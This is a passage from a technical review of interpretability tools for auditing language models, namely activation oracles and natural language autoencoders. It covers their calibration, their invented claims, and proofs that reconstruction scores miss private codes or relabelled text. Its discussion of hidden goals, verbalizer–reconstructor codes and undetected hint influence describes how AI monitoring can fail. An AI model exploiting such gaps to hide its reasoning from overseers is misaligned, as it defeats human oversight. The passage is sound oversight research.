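Here the AUC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Both measures matter, because an oracle that always reported its average accuracy as its confidence would have no calibration error but would not help pick out the correct answers.

On the Qwen oracle, repeated sampling had an error of 5.7%, against 25.5% for the probability of the answer. On the Gemma oracle, the probability of the answer had the lower error. For free text, repeated sampling at its default setting is still the safer choice, because its worst error across the four oracles was smaller than that of the alternatives. Asking the oracles how sure they were did not help. The Gemma oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the largest Qwen oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Having the oracle choose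 from a list worked best for separating right answers from wrong ones, but the auditor must already know the possible answers.

### Why this need not carry over to hidden goals

Calibration describes how often an oracle is right on a particular set of questions. Even within Taboo, it carried over only partly from one set of secret words to another. Fitting a standard correction (Platt scaling) on a random half of the Qwen3-8B oracle's answers reduced the error of the answer probability from 0.258 to 0.018. Fitting it on ten of the words and testing it on the other ten reduced the error only from 0.172 to 0.128. For repeated sampling, the same correction raised the error on new words from 0.061 to 0.094. Adjusting only the randomness of the sampling carried over better, and five labelled words were enough.

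A search for a hidden goal differs from Taboo in more basic ways. One is that every Taboo model has a secret, whereas most models in an audit may have none. Suppose an oracle, asked whether a model has a hidden goal, answers "yes" for 80% of models that have one and 20% of models that do not. If half of the models in a test have a hidden goal, a "yes" is right 80% of the time, and an auditor might attach 80% confidence to it. If only one model in 100 has a hidden goal, a "yes" from the same oracle is right about 4% of the time, since 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198) ≈ 0.04, and 80% confidence would be far too high.

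Mistakes about a model's goals are also likely to be harder to spot than mistakes on Taboo, where a wrong answer is usually a generic word that an auditor can dismiss at once. An oracle asked about goals can draw plausible answers from its own knowledge, and a strong prior can lead it to give the same false answer in nearly every sample. High agreement would then reflect the prior rather than the activations, as it might have for the numbers that the oracles kept repeating in the arithmetic task.

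Torrielli and colleagues note that an auditor looking for an unknown goal has neither a list of answers nor labelled examples, so they suggest using confidence only to decide which answers to check by hand first. That ranking would not change if hidden goals became more or less common, but a strong prior could still put false answers at the top. Jakkli and colleagues recommend running an oracle without activations as a standard check. The auditor can also ask the same question about the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the oracle gives the same answer just as often in these runs, that answer is no evidence that the fine-tuned model has the goal.

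## How natural language autoencoders are trained and where their false claims come from

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbalizer describes an activation in text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The text scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The verbalizer receives the same instructions for every activation, whereas an auditor has to ask an activation oracle a question, and the wording can suggest the answer. Researchers also need activations whose correct descriptions they already know to train an oracle, but not to train an autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, with autoencoders for three Claude models and several open ones. Chalnev independently developed a very similar pair of models for Qwen3-8B.

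Neither training procedure checks whether the text is true, and many of the resulting claims are false. The false claims could come from the examples used at the start of training, from the reward, or from the verbalizer's ability to write more than it can read in an activation.

### Two copies of the target model

The verbalizer *V* starts as a full copy of the target model. Its prompt contains an instruction to write four or five short descriptions of a vector, and one special token marks where the activation *h* goes. The researchers scale *h* to length 1, multiply it by a fixed constant and insert it there. The verbalizer then writes its explanation *z*.

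The reconstructor *R* also starts as a copy of the target model, but it keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. In the main tests on Claude models, that layer was two thirds of the way through the network. The reconstructor reads the explanation, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last activation into the copy. Both networks train to minimise

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

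over activations from a large collection of text and explanations drawn from *V*. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, notes that the comparison ignores length. If *h* and the copy both have length 1 and the angle between them is *θ*, then

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 cos *θ* = 2(1 − cos *θ*)

Any text that helps the reconstructor find the right direction therefore scores well, whether or not it is true.

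The reconstructor also favours restatements of the original input, because it is built from a truncated copy of the target model and tends to produce an activation like the original one when it reads them. Chalnev concluded that this design encourages the verbalizer to guess the input instead of describing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found explanations that quoted the input word for word, but the verbalizer could not reproduce the whole input because their explanations were under 500 tokens and the input texts were longer.

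### The warm start and its leading prompt

A copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation unless it has been trained for the task. In some early runs that started without this training, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

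The prompt for these summaries also asks Claude to pick the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on "what the language model must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". It suggests the kind of answer wanted by telling Claude to imagine a model's internal processing, so that the verbalizer starts out writing the kind of text that researchers want from it later.

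Claude is given the text but not the activation. For example, one training text about a political purge in sixteenth-century Korea breaks off in the middle of the name "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude wrote in its summary that the name has to be completed and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. Any careful reader could have guessed this from the text without measuring anything in the target model, but the verbalizer learns to write such guesses as descriptions of the target model's activation.

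Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit these biases, they drew about 95% of the training text from ordinary documents instead of conversations with an assistant, because ordinary documents contain no assistant whose motives Claude could speculate about.

Even accurate summaries can teach a verbalizer to invent details. Supervised training minimises the average of −ln *V*(*s*|*h*), where *s* is Claude's summary. The minimum is at

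*V*(*s*|*h*) = *p*(*s*|*h*)

so a perfectly trained verbalizer gives each summary the same probability that it has among training texts with that activation. Suppose an activation shows that a text mentions a Joseon king but not which one. Among similar training texts, the summaries name four different kings with frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The verbalizer will name the kings with the same frequencies, and the chance that it names the right one is

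0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

The model is wrong 70% of the time, even though every summary it learned from was correct. It would write "an unidentified king" only as often as Claude did, and Claude had little reason to because it could read the name.

The verbalizer also has to guess the wording of quotations. The prompt encourages Claude to include examples from the text, which Claude can copy, but the verbalizer has only one activation to work from. Denamganaï reports that Anurin found many invented quotations in explanations from publicly released autoencoders and concluded that these autoencoders work largely as summarisers of their input.

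### Rewarding a good reconstruction

After the warm start, training continues without summaries. For each activation, the verbalizers of the open models write a group of explanations, and each explanation receives the reward

*r*(*h*, *z*) = −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Reinforcement learning makes the explanations with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its warm-start version *V*₀, so its full objective is to maximise

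average of *r*(*h*, *z*) − *β* KL(*V* ‖ *V*₀)

Here KL(*V* ‖ *V*₀) is the average of ln[*V*(*z*|*h*)/*V*₀(*z*|*h*)] over explanations drawn from *V*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. It is zero if the verbalizer still writes exactly as it did after the warm start. The penalty helps keep the text readable, but it also helps preserve habits from the warm start, including bad ones. (In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the logarithm of the error in the reward. They introduced it because of large errors on a few unusual activations in Gemma 3 27B, and now suspect that the text would be better without it.)

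The reward applies to a whole explanation. Suppose four explanations of a poem about a rabbit have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The best one correctly describes a children's poem about a rabbit but also mentions a heading that the poem doesn't have. Its reward is 0.15 above the group's average, so training raises the probability of every word in it, including the words about the heading. Over many groups, a heading that never helps should stop gaining from such coincidences. But the reward has no separate penalty for false claims, so one that doesn't increase the error can last a long time.

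Reconstruction improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The finished autoencoders explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma 3 27B, training raised this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

The explanations also became more informative on five tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's traits from context. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so the results help compare autoencoders but do not show that an auditor needs one. Meanwhile, the writing in the explanations steadily got worse.

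### One explanation beside its source

In an example from Claude Opus 4.6, the verbalizer's explanation mixes true and invented claims. The prompt was "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The table lists claims from the explanation of the activation at the line break and compares them with the prompt.

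| Claim in the explanation | Comparison with the prompt |
|---|---|
| The text is a short, playful poem | True |
| Someone grabs a carrot | True |
| The poem includes the words "ate it quick" | Invented |
| It appears under the heading "Foolish poetry!" | Invented |
| Someone asks for help with rhymes | Invented |
| Another line mentions a white jacket and painting in the summer | Invented |
| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | False, the word is "it" |
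| The next line will probably reveal a rabbit | Not in the prompt, but correct about what the model wrote next |

The last claim is the one an auditor would want because it suggests the model had already chosen its rhyme. Steering the model with an edited explanation that replaced the rabbit with a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time, which gives the claim some causal support. The false claim above it may be a garbled version of the same information. If the activation encodes "rabbit" as an upcoming rhyme, a verbalizer trained on summaries of existing text could report it as a word already in the text.

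An auditor who discarded the whole explanation because of the invented heading would lose the useful clue about the rabbit. But the explanation presents both in the same confident style, so the auditor can tell which to believe only by checking the prompt and the model's next line.

### Which claims tend to be false

To measure false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary texts, such as one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted every claim that could be checked against the text, classified it by specificity and judged whether the text supported it. Its judgments were generally reliable but included some mistakes. Zhang and Turner, who later ran their own training experiments on these autoencoders, cite the following rates.

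| Kind of claim | Example | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, the verbalizer listed the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of that dynasty, as a source mentioned in a text that did not mention it. Chalnev saw a similar pattern with a word problem about a girl called Alice who gives away apples, which the verbalizer described as being about a girl called Sarah who gives away marbles. As in the calculation about the kings, it kept the structure but replaced the details with common alternatives.

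Three further findings concern how false claims differ from true ones and whether training removes them:

- **Repetition.** The researchers explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text. Claims from the final explanation that also appeared in earlier ones were more likely to be true.
- **Deletion.** Removing a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing those related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated ones.
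- **Training time.** The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning.

The first two are averages. The effect of deleting a claim was noisy in single transcripts, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim. Repetition across tokens is also a limited test, because neighbouring activations carry similar information and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to name one famous king whenever a text concerns his dynasty, it can make the same mistake at all ten tokens.

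The third finding, that training on reconstruction did not replace false claims with true ones, is surprising because the second finding was that true claims help reconstruction more. One reason may be that false but related claims also help. For example, "King Sejong" in place of "King Jungjong" still directs the reconstructor towards Korean royal history, and leaving the name out would lose that information.

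A later evaluation by Blank and colleagues (2026) was more critical. It tested whether verbalizers could identify the intermediate steps in the reasoning of Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt asks for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. The model answers "Fe", so the verbalizer should mention iron, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. According to Denamganaï, natural language autoencoders recovered much of this content, but nearly every explanation also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Blank and colleagues conclude that when most of the checkable claims are false, the uncheckable ones deserve little confidence.

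Blank and colleagues count an explanation as faulty if it contains even one wrong claim, so longer explanations are more likely to count as faulty. If each claim were independently true 64% of the time, the rate for themes on Opus 4.6, an explanation with five claims would have about an 89% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.64⁵), and one with ten claims about a 99% chance. Even at a 90% rate, 65% of ten-claim explanations would contain an error. Their result is therefore compatible with many individual claims being correct, and an auditor needs the rate per claim to judge how much to believe.

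All of these rates are for claims about the text. Auditors most want to read claims about what the target model wants, plans or suspects, but nobody has a comparable rate for those because they can't be checked against a transcript. That rate could be higher or lower than 64%.

### Tests for a hidden code

If the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code, a false claim such as the invented heading "Foolish poetry!" could give the reconstructor information that a person would never guess from the words. The two networks train together and are rewarded only for how accurate the reconstruction is, so the reward would favour such a code if one emerged.

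Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations before the reconstructor read them, to test whether the information was in the exact wording or the order of the points. A rewrite that kept the meaning would destroy information stored that way.

| Change to the explanation | Effect on the fraction of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the points | Small drop |
| Paraphrase | Small drop |
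| Translate into French | Small drop |
| Rewrite coherently, without contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Condense to two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

The small drops did not grow during training. The larger drops may have grown late in training, but the rewrites that caused them remove content, so a loss is expected with or without a code. The coherent rewrite is still informative because it removed claims that contradict each other, which cannot all be true, and this made the copies worse. Part of the loss may come from true claims removed along with the false ones, but the result fits the finding that false claims help reconstruction when they are related to the text.

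These tests are good evidence against a code hidden in word choice or order, but they cannot rule out a code in the meaning. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and the reconstructor had learned to map "cat" back to dog, the reconstructor could still produce a good copy from a French translation that said "chat". Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling of this kind.

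Denamganaï tested for private conventions differently, by having reconstructors use the explanations to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that included close but false ones. For the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, a reconstructor trained with a different verbalizer, for Gemma 3 12B, did about as well as the original reconstructor. For the Gemma verbalizer, the original reconstructor did about 12 percentage points better, which suggests that the two shared some conventions. The advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, and the cause is unknown. Private conventions did not explain, in either case, why the reconstructors were so poor at picking the true account.

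### Changing only the warm start

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested the influence of Claude's summaries directly by training autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with the code released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the simplest experiment, they added a sentence to every summary stating a view that Qwen was very unlikely to hold: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer added the sentence to every explanation. It disappeared completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the full run.

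They then had Claude express a love of Carthage within the summaries themselves, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. This was slightly harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned the name without praise, one of them in a reference to Carthage College.

Zhang and Turner attribute this to their limit of 150 tokens per explanation. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another, so the verbalizer gets a higher reward by using those tokens for information that varies between activations.

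Zhang and Turner got a very different result when they instructed Claude to write false statements about each text. Claude claimed, for example, that the craft in an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 judged each claim in the explanations of 1,000 new texts, with partial credit. Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text.

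| Measure | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer first trained on false statements ended with almost the same reconstruction score as the normal one, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning raised the normal verbalizer's score by only 0.09, while its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two thirds.

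One text, about following a set of squats with a manual exercise, broke off at "exer". Both verbalizers' descriptions mentioned exercise programmes and correctly stated that the text ended mid-word. The normal verbalizer described the text as marketing for rehabilitation equipment, which was partly right, and the other described a book. Most of the other details in both descriptions had no basis in the text.

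Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses for how an explanation with so many false claims can produce a good copy. One is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true elements. Even when told to write only false statements, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, affects the reconstruction far more than the other paragraphs do. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on that paragraph alone, it reached 0.67.

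Their other hypothesis is that the false claims carry information because Claude invents different falsehoods for different kinds of text, and the reconstructor learns which falsehoods go with which texts. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference for an animal from lists of numbers the other model wrote. The two hypotheses could both be true, but only the first has direct support, from the experiment on the final paragraph. The second is supported only by the analogy and the thematic resemblance of the false claims.

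The study covers one small and fairly old model, and Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in the released configuration. Their normal autoencoder was also much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, although its reconstruction score was higher (0.70 against 0.61). A larger verbalizer might extract more information from each activation and depend less on its warm start. The falling share of plausible claims may also be specific to this model, since the rate of false claims stayed flat in the Claude autoencoders.

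### Weighing the possible causes

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* lists other possible sources of false details besides the verbalizer's prior: a poor match between the activation and the network that reads it, too little supervision, and a bottleneck that loses information. The experiments above provide more specific evidence about natural language autoencoders.

The strongest evidence points to the warm start as a source of false claims. When Zhang and Turner changed only the warm start, the final share of plausible claims differed by a factor of about eleven. False summaries cannot be the usual cause, because Claude normally writes its summaries with the text in view. Even so, only 21% of the normal verbalizer's claims were plausible immediately after it learned from those summaries. The more likely problem, as in the example of the kings, is that the warm start teaches the verbalizer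 to be as specific as a writer who can see the whole text, although it receives only one activation.

Reinforcement learning does little to correct this. In Zhang and Turner's study, it made the normal verbalizer less plausible and the other one only slightly more plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the reward is unlikely to encourage invention directly, because the rate of false claims stayed flat in their own runs. That is reasonable for the Claude models, but a reward that leaves false claims in place throughout training is still part of the problem. Changing the reward is not a simple fix either. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that rewarding a verbalizer for claims the reconstruction depended on raised the score by changing which sentences were counted, without making the claims better grounded.

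More training can make an autoencoder less useful to an auditor. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests autoencoders on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some fell when training continued. Anurin also found that reinforcement learning improved reconstruction while the explanations' success at revealing implanted behaviours declined or fluctuated. An auditor choosing between versions of a verbalizer should therefore compare them on tasks with known answers, since the version with the best reconstruction may not be the most informative. Bazzani and Mossing also developed extensions that reduce the number of false claims.

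The verbalizer can invent claims because, like an activation oracle, it is expressive enough to draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. Chalnev's arithmetic test shows a related failure. Given an activation from just after an expression such as "4 × 7 =", the verbalizer mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit of every two-digit answer, so the verbalizer failed to read information that was there and wrote common numbers instead. However, expressiveness cannot explain the difference between Zhang and Turner's two autoencoders, because both verbalizers started from the same network.

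A verbalizer can also correctly report a specific fact that it could not have guessed. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the released verbalizers to twelve Taboo models whose activations the verbalizers had never been trained on. Each model's secret word was moon, ship or snow. At positions where the text was identical for all three words, the explanations named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizer's prior was the same for all three words, so the difference must have come from the activations.

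The Carthage experiments did not test the kind of bias that would matter most in an audit. The slogan disappeared because it was the same for every text. If Claude's summaries instead tended to mention suspicion whenever a text described a contrived situation, those mentions would help the reconstructor recognise activations from such texts. Reinforcement learning would then favour keeping them, even if the target model suspected nothing. A sentence like "this feels like a constructed scenario" could arise this way. Researchers could test for this with Zhang and Turner's method by adding the suspicion to the summaries of contrived texts for one autoencoder, leaving it out for another, and comparing what the two verbalizers write about the same activations after training.

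## Why accurate reconstruction does not show that an explanation is true

A natural language autoencoder comes with a reconstruction score, and a high score looks like a reason to trust its text. The argument has three steps:

1. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation well, and it has only the text to work from.
2. The text must therefore carry much of the activation's information.
3. The text therefore describes the activation correctly.

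The second step follows from the first, because a reconstructor that ignored the text would produce the same output every time and explain none of the variance. The third step does not follow. A clock that is always an hour slow shows the wrong time, but anyone who knows about the error can work out the exact time from it. Similarly, the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's text and can learn to correct for errors of this kind, but an auditor who reads the text as ordinary English cannot correct for them.

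### Swapping two words

Denamganaï turns this objection into a proof. Let *σ* be a rule that replaces every text with another, one for one, so that no two texts become the same. Change the verbalizer *V* so that it applies the rule to everything it writes, and change the reconstructor *R* so that it undoes the rule before reading. The new pair produces the copy

*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

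This is the copy that the old pair produced, so every score that depends only on activations and their copies stays the same.

Two words are enough to show the effect. Suppose a verbalizer can write only "test" or "real", and the rule swaps them.

| Activation | What the target model takes the conversation for | Old text | New text | Copy, both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A test | test | real | (0.96, 0.28) |
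| (0, 1) | Real use | real | test | (0.28, 0.96) |

Each copy has a squared error of 0.08, and each activation lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the mean, (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs therefore explain 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84 of the variance, but an auditor who reads the new text gets the wrong answer every time.

An auditor who reads the swapped text does exactly as well as someone who reads the original and mentally makes the same swap. How much a reader learns therefore depends on whether the verbalizer and the reader use words in the same way, and no reconstruction score measures that.

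The proof does not show that training produces such swaps. The warm start and the penalty for moving away from it would discourage a wholesale swap. Denamganaï also allows that, among the autoencoders that training produces, higher scores may go with more readable text. But no score can guarantee that the text is readable.

### Correct information that earns no reward

The reward can also ignore text that is both true and informative. Lek and colleagues show this for the usual setting, in which activations and copies all have length 1. Let *μ* be the average of the activations that fit a given text. For a copy *u*,

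average of ‖*h* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2*μ* · *u*

The best copy points in the same direction as *μ*, which gives an error of 2 − 2‖*μ*‖. So the best achievable score depends only on the average of the remaining candidates.

The paper's example has four equally likely activations, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Their average is zero, so the lowest possible error without any text is 2. The text "horizontal" leaves only right and left, which also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The text "right or up" leaves two activations whose average is (0.5, 0.5), and the error falls to 0.59. Training therefore rewards only the second text, even though both rule out half of the activations.

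In an audit, "horizontal" might correspond to "the model has a firm view on whether this is a test", which leaves open whether the model thinks this is a test. An auditor would want to know that, but the verbalizer would gain nothing by including it.

Bazzani and Mossing found that as they trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, the explanations became worse at revealing a book's historical period, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. They suggest that details that helped reconstruction more may have displaced details an auditor could use.

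### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld put the objection in philosophical terms. Their example is the explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state, and the second half explains what it does. If the reconstructor can place the copy from the first half alone, deleting the second half does not lower the score. Replacing the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the copy, whether or not the claim was true.

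An experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 tested whether a feature inside the model plays the role that an explanation gives it. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the Texas feature to work out its original answer.

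Accurate reconstruction does not show that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from the question to the answer. An idealised reconstructor that recovered only Texas from each phrase would score them equally.

Editing an explanation can change what the target model does, which could be taken as evidence that the explanation is true. When the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, the model often produced a different rhyme, and when they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation about even numbers, the model's choices changed too. Šekrst and Geld answer that the edited word makes the reconstructor produce a vector in a different region of activation space, and that steering the model then shows that this region affects the output. The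 state could still be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer, because all three would respond to the steering in the same way. They are right that the evidence comes from the steering and not from the reconstruction score, but the steering does rule out explanations in which the state has nothing to do with the choice.

The deletion test in the previous section doesn't show that accurate reconstruction means an explanation is true either. True claims did help reconstruction more than false ones, but all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test covered only identifying claims.

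### Changing one claim at a time

If the reconstruction depended on each claim in an explanation, a high score would at least show that the claims mattered. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto measured how often they do. The study used the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled the similarity between activation and copy:

score = (similarity − chance similarity) / (1 − chance similarity)

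Chance similarity is the average similarity between a copy and some other activation. The explanations scored 0.84. A language model then changed one specific claim at a time, and Dingeto counted the reconstruction as depending on that claim if the score fell by more than 0.05. The score fell that much for 2.1% of 1,517 claims. A stricter threshold gave 1.6%, and a looser one gave 4.2%.

These figures are lower bounds because the method misses a good deal. In a control with a topic that the activation did encode, a related test recovered the topic only 28% of the time. An earlier editing model often rewrote the words around a claim as well as the claim itself, which inflated the count about sevenfold. The model used for the 2.1% figure made valid changes 99.3% of the time.

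Larger changes to the text show where the high score comes from.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor uses the meaning of the text, mainly its general subject. Linear probes on the same activations were also about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the gist. Many of the details were probably missing from the activations, or present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

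In a test described by Denamganaï, Jai Sood (2026) appended a sentence to an explanation, instead of changing what was already there, and checked whether the reconstructor used it. If the copy moves closer to the activation, the sentence supplied something the explanation lacked. But a false sentence can do that too, like the wrong king's name in the previous section. If the copy stays where it was, the reconstructor may have ignored a true sentence.

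### False wording that only the pair understands

Dingeto tested whether a verbalizer and a reconstructor can develop a private language. The test needed activations whose content was known exactly, so Dingeto trained small networks on stories built from a template. Each story gives a name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the first three details and before the last two, so it cannot contain the activity or the ending.

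All five autoencoders that Dingeto trained in the standard way on these networks developed private codes, which are false wording that the reconstruction depends on. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The table breaks down the explanation, which scored 0.94.

| Claim in the explanation | In the story | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | Forest | 0.10 |
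| She carries a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. The word "paint" had the largest effect, although the activation could not have held any information about what Mia did next. The word evidently gave the reconstructor information about something else.

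Dingeto then had the explanations read by a second reconstructor, trained without any text from the verbalizer under test. In the parts of the sentence that carried codes, the share of claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The true claims kept their influence. If the second reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims would have lost influence too, so the codes were specific to the verbalizer and its original reconstructor.

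These networks are tiny and each part of a story has at most 20 possible words, which may make codes unusually easy to form. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Denamganaï found signs of shared conventions in the Gemma autoencoder but none in the Qwen one.

### Better copies and more false claims

Lek and colleagues had a language model check each claim in an explanation against the source text. For the released autoencoders, the text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma 3 12B, and 76% for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The explanations were still informative. A judge given only the explanations correctly answered 79% to 86% of the questions about the text's topic, grammar and similar properties, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 97% of the time.

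They then trained new autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 1.5 8B and followed them through training. As reconstruction improved, so did a measure of how well an explanation separates its own text from a very similar one. For example, it should show whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent one to Alice. But the explanations also got worse on an index that averages two ratios:

index = ½ (share of false claims / share at the start + writing defects / defects at the start)

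"False" here covers contradicted and unsupported claims. This index's correlation with the variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

It is easy to read too much into these correlations. Half of the index measures bad writing, such as repetition and unfinished sentences. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, whatever the cause, and the correlation does not show how much either one rose. Late in training, the share of false claims was at most 11 percentage points above its starting level.

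This reduces the apparent conflict with the Claude results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, but the writing got worse, so half of the index would probably have risen for Claude as well. The remaining disagreement is between a flat rate and a modest rise, and several differences between the studies could explain it. The Claude models are probably better at extracting detail from an activation than models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The warm-start summaries came from Claude in one study and from a Qwen model in the other, and the two teams used different texts and judges. Zhang and Turner's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the share of plausible claims fell, is consistent with smaller models doing worse. Neither study found that false claims became rarer, but nobody has applied one measure to both groups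 of models, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

### Picking the true account from a line-up

An explanation full of errors could still help an auditor if the parts that mattered were true. Denamganaï tested this with line-ups, each containing one true account and up to eight false ones. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, such as what the user asks for, then changed one or two of its claims to produce the false versions. In one line-up, the true account mentioned a "reality-shifting" adventure and a false account mentioned a "time-traveling" one. A judge read the explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation and picked the account that the explanation supported.

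The basic score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. Since the rivals are edited copies, a judge can sometimes spot the original without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with an explanation from a different conversation and used the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. For Gemma 3 12B, it was about 25% of the possible gain. A judge that read the transcript achieved 92% to 100%.

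The same judge did much better when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, gaining 68% to 73% on Qwen. The explanations usually let it identify the conversation but seldom let it tell the true account from a close rival. Training does not reward a verbalizer for making that distinction possible, because the reward compares each copy with a single activation and does not test whether the text rules out a similar but false description.

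Denamganaï also tested whether the judge uses the text it is given, with a method based on Sood's. Adding a nonsense word, "zorblax", to the true account and the explanation, but not to the rivals, raised the score to 0.976, so the judge does use the text.

The comparison somewhat favors the transcript, because a rival account entered the line-up only if another model had rejected it after reading the transcript. This guarantees the transcript a high score. Even a much smaller model gained 63% from the transcript, though, so the answers were not hard to find there. The explanation also covers only one activation, which may already have lost the details. A linear probe on that activation gained only 17%, and 5% after the true account was reworded. An auditor who reads explanations from many positions might do better.

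An auditor can read the user's request in the transcript, so the more relevant test is whether an explanation reveals something the transcript leaves open. Denamganaï gave the two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and checked whether the hint had caused the answer by running the same question without it. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer separated answers caused by the hint from the others with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no judge reading them gained more than 8%.

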